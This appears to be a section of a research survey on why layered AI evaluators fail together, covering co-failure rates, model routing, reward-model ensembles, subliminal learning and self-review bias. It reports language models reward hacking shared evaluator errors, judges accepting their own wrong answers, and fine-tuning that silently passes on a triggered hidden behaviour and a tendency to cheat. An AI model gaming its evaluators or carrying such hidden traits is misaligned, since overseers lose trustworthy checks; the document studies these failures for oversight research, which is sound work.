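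If we know only the individual miss rates, β in this example could be anything from 0 to 1/2. This follows from a general result that Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), a different researcher, derives in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*. If we also know that every pair is independent, β must be between 0 and 1/4. Narrowing the range further requires counting the flaws that all three evaluators miss. With only two evaluators, their miss rates and error correlation determine β, as the formula for two levels showed.

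The best distribution also depends on how the verdicts combine. If any evaluator can reject an item, the column without a shared blind spot is ideal because no flaw gets through. Under majority voting it is the worse of the two, letting through 3/4 of the flaws, compared with 1/4 in the other column and 1/2 under full independence. The effective number of votes is three in every case, so a developer could not use it to detect these differences.

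### The measured rates

Chen tested the full pool on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, and smaller pools on programming contest problems and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Programs checked all the answers except those to science questions asked without answer choices. The 95% intervals give the range of true rates compatible with the counts.

| | Mathematics | Code | Science, with answer options | Science, without options |
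|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 | 18 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 | 79 |
| Questions all models got wrong | 17 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Co-failure rate β | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% | 12.7% |
| 95% interval for β | 3.0–8.1% | 2.6–17.6% | 0–3% | 6.2–22.0% |

Chen used pairwise data to predict how often all 67 AI models would fail the same mathematics question. The method assumes that each model has a hidden score on every question and answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. The scores are normally distributed and correlated. Chen set each threshold to match the model's error rate, and each correlation to match how often the pair was wrong together. The method predicts that all 67 models would fail together on about 2.3% of the 330 questions, or fewer than eight, but they did so on 17. A simpler version, with one average correlation for all pairs, predicts 2.1%. The observed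 rate is about 2.5 times this simpler prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. For code, the observed rate was 1.7 times what the more detailed version predicted, but this is based on only five questions.

This gap is easy to exaggerate. The correlation between hidden scores averaged 0.78, while φ was 0.53. Using 0.53 in the calculation instead of 0.78 gives a prediction of 0.16%, which makes joint failure look 32 times as common as predicted. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis and corrected it. Even the 2.3% prediction is a little too low, because the estimated correlations were not mathematically compatible and the adjustment that made them compatible lowered their average.

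Chen attributes the remaining gap to a small group of questions that all the models get wrong. A pairwise correlation does not separate these questions from ordinary overlapping errors, as in the earlier example where 8.9% of flaws were common blind spots. In random subsets of the pool, there was no gap with two models, and the gap grew steadily with the number of models. Pairwise data would therefore probably mislead a developer much less with three or four levels of evaluation than with 67 models, although the three-evaluator example shows that this is not guaranteed.

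Using models from several companies would have lowered the error correlation, φ, only slightly. In a pool of 15 models from nine companies, φ was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies on a mixed set of questions. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 and 0.38. If two levels each miss 20% of flaws, reducing φ from 0.53 to 0.46 lowers the share of flaws that pass both from 12.4% to 11.3%.

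### Answer options and guessing

The models had no joint failures on the science questions when they could choose among options. To test whether the format was the reason, Chen removed the options from the same questions. Among the models and questions shared by both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and all 18 models got the same ten of the 79 questions wrong.

Guessing is part of the explanation, as on the Colombian law questions. If 18 models guess at random among four options, they will all be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. An evaluator who only has to say "sound" or "flawed" has just two options. Three evaluators who toss coins would all pass a flaw just one time in eight, but at least one of them would also reject a sound item seven times in eight. A low co-failure rate is therefore reassuring only if false alarms are rare too. Asking evaluators to name the flaw would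 be a stricter test, much as removing the multiple-choice options was.

The 12.7% is less certain than its interval suggests, because five AI judges graded the free-text answers by majority vote. If the judges share a blind spot and reject an unusual but correct answer, every model that gave it is marked wrong. The share of questions that every model gets wrong falls to 3.8% (three questions) if one favourable judge is enough, and rises to 24.1% (19 questions) if the judges must be unanimous. Chen also could not use 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model's answer was missing. These were harder on average, so the rate for the whole set may be higher.

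### The mathematics figure under other conditions

The best of Chen's 67 models solved 83.6% of the mathematics questions, which is low for 2026. Chen had left out versions built purely for long reasoning, because they make it harder to grade answers of limited length. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) let three models reason for up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) and sampled each one 30 times on all 500 problems in the same collection. Llama 3.3 70B was right 76.2% of the time. Two reasoning models from NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano with 9 billion parameters and Nemotron Super with 49 billion, were each right 96.1% of the time.

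When each of the three models answers once, all three are wrong on about 2.0% of problems. Adding models to a pool under the same conditions can only lower β, and two of these three models were also among the 67, so the larger pool should have had the lower rate, but its rate was 5.2%. The choice of questions can't explain the difference, because 2.0% of all 500 problems is ten, fewer than the 17 out of 330 that Josef Chen found all 67 models got wrong. The difference must come from how the models ran or how the answers were graded.

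Across all 90 attempts per problem by the three models, each problem received at least one answer that matched its key, so wrong answer keys are an unlikely cause of the 17 joint failures. The failures were also not permanent. The co-failure rate of a set of evaluators depends on conditions such as the time allowed for reasoning and the number of samples.

A developer therefore has to measure β with its own evaluators and settings, and needs many known flaws to do it. Josef Chen proposes using the lower end of the interval to find the largest gain a router could bring. The upper end, 8.1% for the mathematics figure, matters more for judging how many flaws might slip past every level. Even if no flaw in a sample gets past every level, the true rate may be above zero. To be 95% confident that β is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 flawed items with no joint miss.

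### Choosing models that fail on different questions

The gap between the best model and the oracle suggests that choosing a model for each question could raise accuracy, but in practice routers capture little of that gap. On a mix of easier questions, where the oracle was 4.4 points ahead of the best model, Chen tried four routers. The most successful captured 9% of the gap, which could be chance. Another, in which GPT-5 mini read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best model. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar pattern on five benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, but the leading routers all scored close together, below the oracle.

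A developer can instead choose a fixed team whose members have different weaknesses. In the shared-blind-spot column of the earlier table, all three evaluators miss arithmetical flaws. Adding a fourth evaluator that catches every legal, technical and factual flaw but no arithmetical ones leaves β at 25%, even though that evaluator catches 75% of flaws. Adding one that catches only the arithmetical flaws, which are 25% of the total, brings β down to zero. Choosing the fourth evaluator by accuracy alone can therefore lead to the worse choice, because the better addition depends on what the others already catch.

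Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. For correlated models, they propose adding one at a time, each time choosing the model that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the right answer, given the answers of those already chosen. This did better than picking the most accurate models on two sets of exam questions and a set of film reviews. On one medical question, for example, a team of models from different companies with an average accuracy of 72% was right, while a team with an average of 81% was wrong because most of its members were GPT models that made the same error.

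The same paper calculates how far more models could help when all of them are equally accurate and equally correlated. With accuracy α and correlation ρ between the hidden scores, the error rate of an unlimited panel approaches

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 80% and ρ is 0.78, the average that Josef Chen measured in mathematics, the panel is still wrong 17% of the time. This is the error of the panel's best combined decision, not its co-failure rate, which would go to zero under the same assumptions. Chen's measurements suggest that joint failures are in fact more common than this kind of calculation implies.

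Other researchers also found that neither accuracy nor variety is enough as a selection rule. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) tested teams in which several models propose answers and another summarises them. Choosing the most accurate proposers and choosing the most varied ones failed in different ways, and the most accurate proposer did not always help the summariser most. *OrchSLM* (2026), a study of teams of small models, found that each extra model raised the share of questions that at least one member got right, but the accuracy of the team's final answers typically peaked at three or four models. The extra models also added consistent wrong answers, which made the correct ones harder to pick out. This is less of a problem for layered evaluation with a veto, where one correct objection is enough, than for panels that vote.

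### Different models or repeated samples of the best one

A developer limited to three answers per question can ask three models once each or the best model three times. Mixing models carelessly is a poor choice. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the pool of 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, a group's majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

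To separate the effect of variety from the effect of quality, Chen then compared six models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro (74% to 86.5%) with repeated samples of the best single model. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples of one model, so three answers are worth about 1.6 effective votes if they come from different models and 1.2 if they come from the same one. With three answers each, the mixed team was on average 2.7 points more accurate than the best model sampled repeatedly.

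Chen repeated the comparison with 60 random divisions of the samples, and the mixed team won every time, by between 1.0 and 5.0 points. All 60 used the same models and questions, so they are not independent confirmations. On MATH-500, where the errors of different models were more alike (φ = 0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen considers the benefit of variety supported in only one setting.

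The NVIDIA models in Teng-Ruei Chen's study also allow a fair comparison, because they are almost equally accurate. In the table, a problem counts as solved if either of two answers is right. The correlations can be calculated from the published rates.

| Two answers from | Problems solved | Both answers wrong | Error correlation φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, sampled twice | 97.54% | 2.46% | 0.62 |
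| Super, sampled twice | 97.27% | 2.73% | 0.69 |
| Nano and Super, once each | 97.70% | 2.30% | 0.57 |

If the errors were independent, both answers would be wrong on only 0.15% of problems. Changing the model lowered φ a little and prevented few joint failures. Both models come from one developer, and a pair from different companies might differ more. Sampling Nano three times solved 97.99% of problems, exactly as many as asking Nano, Super and Llama once each. Nano is also much cheaper to run than Super.

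Sampling Nano again works here because it has hardly any blind spots on these problems. It failed all 30 times on only two of the 500, whereas Llama 3.3 70B did so on 45. Sampling Llama more would probably not help much with those 45, but Nano or Super solved each of them at least once.

### Predicting shared failures without graded answers

Testing evaluators to find ones that complement each other requires many items with trusted answers. Tieman and Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared failures without graded answers. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to measure how different two models' texts are.

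A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so it shrinks two texts more effectively together if they share patterns. Write C(x) for the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) for the size when the program compresses x and y as one text. The distance between them is

**(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).**

If x takes 1,000 bytes, y takes 1,200 and the two together take 1,800, the distance is 800/1,200, or 0.67. The distance is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for texts with nothing in common.

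Two texts can also look close only because they use the same characters about equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the bytes in each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts predicted. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text.

They then compared these distances with the models' shared wrong answers, corrected for chance, on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice or numerical tests. Models that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of responses. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, although on six the benchmark's own interval included zero. Average excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086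 among the most distant. When pairs were grouped by differences in meaning instead, the average barely changed, from 0.141 for the closest pairs to 0.139 for the most distant.

The link is a weak guide for choosing individual evaluators, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the rankings. It also depends on the scrambling step. Without that step, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure, so another reasonable-looking measure could lead a developer to the opposite choice. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams of distant models perform better. And because their measure describes pairs, it has the same limit as φ in the three-evaluator example. It could help a developer draw up a shortlist of evaluators, but finding the flaws they all miss still requires testing them together on known flaws.

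## Repeated samples and retrained copies of one model

A developer who wants several evaluators but has only one model can vary it in four ways. The easiest is to run the model again, because random sampling may produce a different answer. Changing the prompt takes little more work. Fine-tuning the model again on the same data with a different training seed produces a copy with slightly different weights. Repeating pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text, takes the most resources.

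### Thirty estimates from one model

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Averaging should work well on such problems, because overestimates can cancel underestimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each team consisted of 2 to 30 copies of one model, all given the same prompt.

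They measured errors in orders of magnitude. An answer ten times too large has an error of 1, and an answer ten times too small has an error of −1. A team's answer is the average on this scale. Each error then has two parts:

**error of one answer = the model's average error on that question + the deviation of that answer from the average.**

Adding more copies shrinks the part of the error that varies between runs and leaves the shared part unchanged. Suppose the true number is 1,000 and three runs answer 8,000, 10,000 and 12,500. Their errors on a log10 scale are about 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The team's answer is 10,000, with an error of 1.0, so the team does no better than its average member.

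The models in the study mostly behaved like this. For a typical model, the first part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors across questions. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. By Kish's formula, thirty answers from one model are worth 1.10 independent answers. Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.591 would be worth 1.65. (These correlations compare the sizes of errors, so they are not values of φ and do not fit the two-level formula.)

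Teams of thirty copies had 1.7% less error than a single copy for the median model, and 5.4% less at most. To see what averaging could have achieved, Fortuna and Bertalanič simulated teams whose errors had the same sizes but random signs, so that overestimates and underestimates cancelled. Those teams had 74–79% less error than a single copy.

The copies did not influence one another, and for a fixed question the deviations of two teammates had a correlation close to zero. They still tended to err together because every run had the same bias toward error on a given question. Eckhardt and Lee's programmers failed together for a similar reason, though here the population is the runs of a single model.

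The two correlations also roughly divide the error variance. About 59% is shared across models, 31% is specific to one model, and 9% is random variation between runs. Sampling again can remove only the 9%. Adding other models can also reduce the 31%, but averaging answers from this pool cannot reduce the 59%.

### Wrong answer keys and other explanations

Part of the shared error arises because all 15 models overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at about two million. This tendency explains about 17% of the error that a model repeats on every run. With this tendency removed, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.60–0.69.

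Wrong answer keys could produce the same pattern, so Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by a factor of 30 or more. They found 29 such questions out of 529. They could independently check the value for only four, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 lowered the typical error per question, averaged over the models, by only 5.3%, so faulty keys are not the main cause. This check cannot find a wrong key on a question where the models disagree. It may also remove some real shared mistakes, which would make faulty keys look more important than they are.

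Several attempts to make the copies more varied had little effect:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 | Answers within a team spread about four times as widely, but team error changed by about 1% at most |
| Giving each member of a mixed team a different method for breaking down the problem | Error fell by 4.6%, which was not significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested |
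| Letting five copies read and revise one another's answers | Disagreement fell by 93%, but the error that all copies share stayed the same |
| Combining five different models of similar accuracy | Error fell by 6.6% compared with the average of their own teams, but the mixture did not beat the best model's team |

The revision result matters most for layered evaluation. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the questions after two rounds of revision. The answers they agreed on were about as wrong as before, but an observer who saw only the final answers might take the agreement for strong confirmation.

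Accuracy also mattered much more than variety. Across mixtures of five models, team error correlated almost perfectly with the members' average error (0.98) and only weakly with how similar their mistakes were (−0.10). None of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

These models were small by 2026 standards and could not reason at length, so the figure of 0.906 may not apply to leading models. The correlation also depends on the questions. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, the correlation between two runs was 0.73, and a team of thirty copies of one model cut the error by 21.7%. Repeated samples of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano on mathematics problems were similarly useful because its errors varied from run to run.

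Rereading the same material has the same limit. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a 2026 paper on adding AI agents without adding evidence, models repeatedly extracted information from the same document. The results were inconsistent with the assumption that each reading's errors are independent.

### Reward models trained from different seeds

Retraining changes the weights themselves, so it might remove errors that resampling cannot. The most detailed early test used reward models, the networks that Leike and colleagues proposed for predicting a user's feedback. A typical reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

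**P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).**

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A developer can then train a language model to earn high scores, or generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods tend to find responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if they overrate different responses.

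Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the reward models have to be. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their training seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each one saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are faithful to a news article.

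On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 new responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the one doing the choosing also overrated the responses it chose, while those from other runs gave them much lower scores.

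The next table shows how well groups of five reward models chose Reddit summaries. A win means that a larger reward model gave the chosen summary a higher score than one taken from the language model without any selection.

| Evaluators | Win rate | Prompts without a win |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 10.0% |

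New fine-tuning seeds removed about a seventh of the failures, and new pretraining seeds removed about a third. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data. Groups with different pretraining seeds again did best on the Reddit summaries. On the assistant task, both kinds of group beat a single reward model, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant when the reward models only chose among finished responses.

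### What no ensemble removed

When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against these groups, some errors remained in every case. Assistants learned to answer with lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but the share rose to about half in the answers of assistants trained against three of the five reward models, and also against their average. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to fault for inaccuracy.

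The training data gave the reward models little guidance about extreme responses, such as very long summaries, so they had to extrapolate, and all of them did so in the same direction. All five pretraining runs used the same architecture and web text, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the seed but not how much a different corpus would add.

Later work looked at larger differences between reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about achievement and independence, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a reward model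 on each base with the same preference data, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

The difference also appeared in the base models before any reward training. It persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. A developer who fine-tunes the same base several times will therefore probably reproduce its leanings each time. Using another base changes the leanings but does not make them correct.

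Even evaluators from different families can fail together when a model is trained to win their approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average approval of four evaluators: itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with more training it fell while the reward kept rising. Because one evaluator was the model in training, the group was less independent than four outside judges would have been.

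### Why the judges' own scores cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement among judges can reveal errors that only some of them make, but Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it cannot reveal errors they all share without outside information. Suppose every judge scores long answers one point too high. The scores are then exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better and the judges had made no mistake, so no calculation on the scores can separate the two cases.

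A shared error does more harm when the judges' scores are used to choose the best of many responses. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judges' errors are normally distributed and equally variable, then on average the judges overrate the winner among K responses by at most σ√(2 ln K / n), apart from any error that affects all responses to a prompt equally. Here σ is the standard deviation of one judge's errors, and n is the panel's effective number of votes.

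With 64 responses, the limit for a single judge is 2.9σ. Five independent judges lower it to 1.3σ, but five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 lower it only to 2.4σ, and at a correlation of 0.9 it is still 2.8σ. Near-copies therefore give almost no protection against a language model that searches for their mistakes, and judges with moderately correlated errors give only a little.

Rules that depend on agreement can discard useful warnings. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains models on scores from several judges and drops the responses they disagree on most. According to the paper, this could exclude cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. In layered evaluation, those cases most need a person's attention.

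### Subliminal learning and the shared starting point

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest why models that share pretraining remain so alike. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A developer instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, then asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
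2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction about cats, learns from the remaining sequences by fine-tuning.
4. The developer asks the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which is that if the student starts from the teacher's initial weights, then, under suitable conditions, training it on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the teacher's direction. Two models with the same weights respond to a training example in much the same way, so the change that makes a student imitate the teacher's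 numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. In a model with different weights, a different change may reproduce the numbers without affecting which animal it names as its favourite.

Fine-tuning a second evaluator from the same base may therefore produce less independence than a developer expects, especially if the first evaluator wrote or labelled the training data. Deleting suspicious examples would not necessarily help, because the numbers in these experiments looked harmless. The effect also extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a new skill (better letter counting), a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and a tendency to cheat in tasks where the model acts on its own, although transfer depended heavily on the exact set-up. None of these traits is a judge's blind spot, so applying the results to evaluators is an inference.

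### How far a trait travels between different models

In later experiments, transfer through numbers was strongest between copies of one model, but results differ on whether it happens between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a cat-loving Qwen model wrote a million number sequences, and Qwen and Llama students trained on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with 0 out of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

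Tang and colleagues separated the effects of shared initial weights and shared training data using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models that include versions with different initial weights and training data. The Pythia versions with different data saw the same text in a different order, while the OLMo versions were trained on different collections of text. They counted a run as successful if the student named the target animal with higher probability than every control student did.

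| What teacher and student share | Successful runs, Pythia | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points | Successful runs, OLMo | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

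Transfer happened even when the models shared neither weights nor data, so a common starting point is not necessary. But changing any one of these reduced the typical gain by about two thirds or more. Initial weights mattered more than data order for Pythia, while for OLMo the text collection mattered slightly more than the initial weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students' general language ability had suffered, so it may overstate how much transfer happens in practice.

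Traits pass more easily between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, not just from the words it chose. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students from the same base as the teacher had no consistent advantage. Part of the signal came from the probabilities of animal names. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly found that a separately pretrained Pythia model picked up a trait as well as a model with the teacher's own starting weights did. The paper attributes this to similarities in how separately trained models represent words. Developers often train models on another model's outputs, so a judge from a different company could still acquire traits from a teacher it shares with the model it evaluates.

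Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. It occurred only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer while retraining all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not always necessary. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training but in about 13% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Testing copies for inherited traits under one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

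### Ranking the four options

The evidence supports an order, although the studies measured different things and their gains are not directly comparable.

| What differs between the copies | Additional cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | One more run | Thirty samples cut the error on Fermi problems by 1.7% |
| Prompt | One more run and some writing | Small and inconsistent |
| Fine-tuning seed | One more fine-tuning run | Five reward models raised the win rate by 2.0 points |
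| Pretraining seed | A complete pretraining run | Five reward models raised the win rate by 4.7 points |

The top and bottom of this list are the most certain, because a new sample removes only random errors and a new pretraining run did better than new fine-tuning in a direct comparison. The order of the middle two is a guess. Different prompts partly separated copies of the same judge in Scarinci and colleagues' panel but hardly mattered in Nogueira and colleagues' study of generated code. Fine-tuning on different preference data might well do more than a new prompt or a new seed.

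Even a new pretraining run keeps the same corpus, architecture and developer's methods, and few developers would pay for one just to get another judge. Renting a competitor's model is much cheaper and changes more. On the Fermi problems, doing so lowered the correlation between two answers from 0.906 to 0.591, which is still far from independence.

Whichever option a developer chooses, it is worth checking that the copies differ as intended. Tang and colleagues found that a published set of Pythia models, which were supposed to have different initial weights, had not used different seeds to set them. They had to train new models before they could run the comparison.

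## Review by the same model and by a different one

Most of the studies so far compared answers that models gave separately to the same question. A reviewer instead reads finished work and decides whether to approve it. A copy of the author could still catch the author's mistakes, since checking is often easier than solving. For example, someone who can't solve an equation can still plug in a proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. But if the author misread a picture, a copy may misread it in the same way and approve the mistake.

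### Accepting one's own wrong answers

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. They used six small open models that accept images and text, three of them trained for medicine. Each model answered questions from five collections, and the researchers kept the wrong answers. All six models then judged each of the 20,394 wrong answers, giving 122,364 verdicts. Each verdict came from a fresh conversation that did not reveal which model had written the answer. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a miss.

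A model might accept many of its own errors simply because it is lenient and accepts nearly everything. Its errors might also be unusually plausible, so that every judge tends to accept them. To separate these effects, Jin and colleagues worked with odds, the probability of accepting an answer divided by the probability of rejecting it. An 80% chance of acceptance is odds of 4. In simplified form, their statistical model is

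**odds of acceptance = leniency of the judge × plausibility of the author's errors × own-error factor,**

where the own-error factor applies only if judge and author are the same model. Suppose judge A is four times as lenient as judge B, and A's errors are twice as plausible as B's. Without any own-error effect, the acceptance rates could look like this:

| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
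|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 89% (odds 8) | 80% (odds 4) |
| Judge B | 67% (odds 2) | 50% (odds 1) |

Both models accept A's errors more often than B's, by the same factor of two in the odds. Now suppose that each model's odds of accepting an error triple when the error is its own. A would accept 96% of its own errors, and B would accept 75% of its own. B would then accept its own errors more often than A's, even though A's are more plausible, and neither leniency nor plausibility can explain that.

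Six models give enough combinations to estimate a separate own-error factor for each judge. The full statistical model also allows for differences between questions, including how readily each judge accepts wrong answers to each question. All six factors were well above 1, from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma. If a judge would accept 60% of other models' wrong answers to a question, a factor of 2.32 means a 78% chance that it accepts its own wrong answer, and a factor of 8.53 means a 93% chance.

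Jin and colleagues then asked whether the models simply prefer their own answers, right or wrong. They took 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and had all six models judge each one. On average, a judge accepted its own correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers. For wrong answers, the difference was about 18 points. But for three of the six models, the preference was about equally strong for right and wrong answers, or stronger for right ones.

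This pattern makes sense if the judge mostly solves the problem again and so tends to accept answers that match its own. In another test, the models answered again without seeing their original answers. Out of 1,503 wrong answers, the new attempt repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 76% of cases and was correct in only 8%. Hiding the original answer therefore does little to help a model whose mistake comes from how it reads the image. Jin and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause. Shared blind spots and a familiar writing style could both contribute, and larger models may behave differently.

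A model can also be lenient because it recognises work as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in one of their own earlier turns in the conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the work made little difference, and presenting the work in a new conversation largely avoided the problem.

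### Checking mathematical proofs

Results are less consistent for larger models working on mathematics. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for *Hard2Verify*. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, counting a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake. The three models then marked the same steps, including those in their own solutions.

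Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's proofs, not in its own. This pattern is more likely to mean that Gemini's errors are hard for any reviewer to spot, like the more plausible errors of model A in the example, than that Gemini is especially bad at spotting its own. Pandit and colleagues did not estimate a separate own-error factor, so Gemini may still have one, but GPT-5 shows no sign of it. Self-review may also work better for mathematics than for medical images, because a reviewer can work through a written step again but has to rely on the same visual ability when it looks at a scan again.

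Both studies suggest that an outside reviewer catches more flaws but also rejects more correct work. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Jin and colleagues' judges were also more likely to reject correct answers when they came from other models. A different reviewer may therefore catch more flaws partly because it objects more often, and someone has to deal with the additional false alarms.

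### Two reviews of the same document

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a developer who can afford two reviews should get the second from the same model or a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a missing function. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude as the reviewer in some and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in others. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors.

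In the main comparison, every reviewer started a new session and saw only the document.

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews. Its lead of 4.1 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 10.3. (One GPT-5.4 session failed, so that comparison leaves out a document.)

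One Claude review found 56 errors. One GPT-5.4 review found 64, as many as two Claude reviews. Much of the mixed pair's advantage could therefore come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song's design cannot separate these two explanations because it used only one model at each level of capability.

There is still some evidence that using a different model helps. The second Claude review added only 8 errors to the 56 that the first had found, whereas GPT-5.4 added 29. The counts give an error correlation φ of about 0.31 between the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews, and of 0.36 to 0.49 between the two Claude reviews, depending on which of Claude's other two runs Song combined with the first. None of these values is near 0, so even the mixed pair found fewer errors than two independent reviewers would have.

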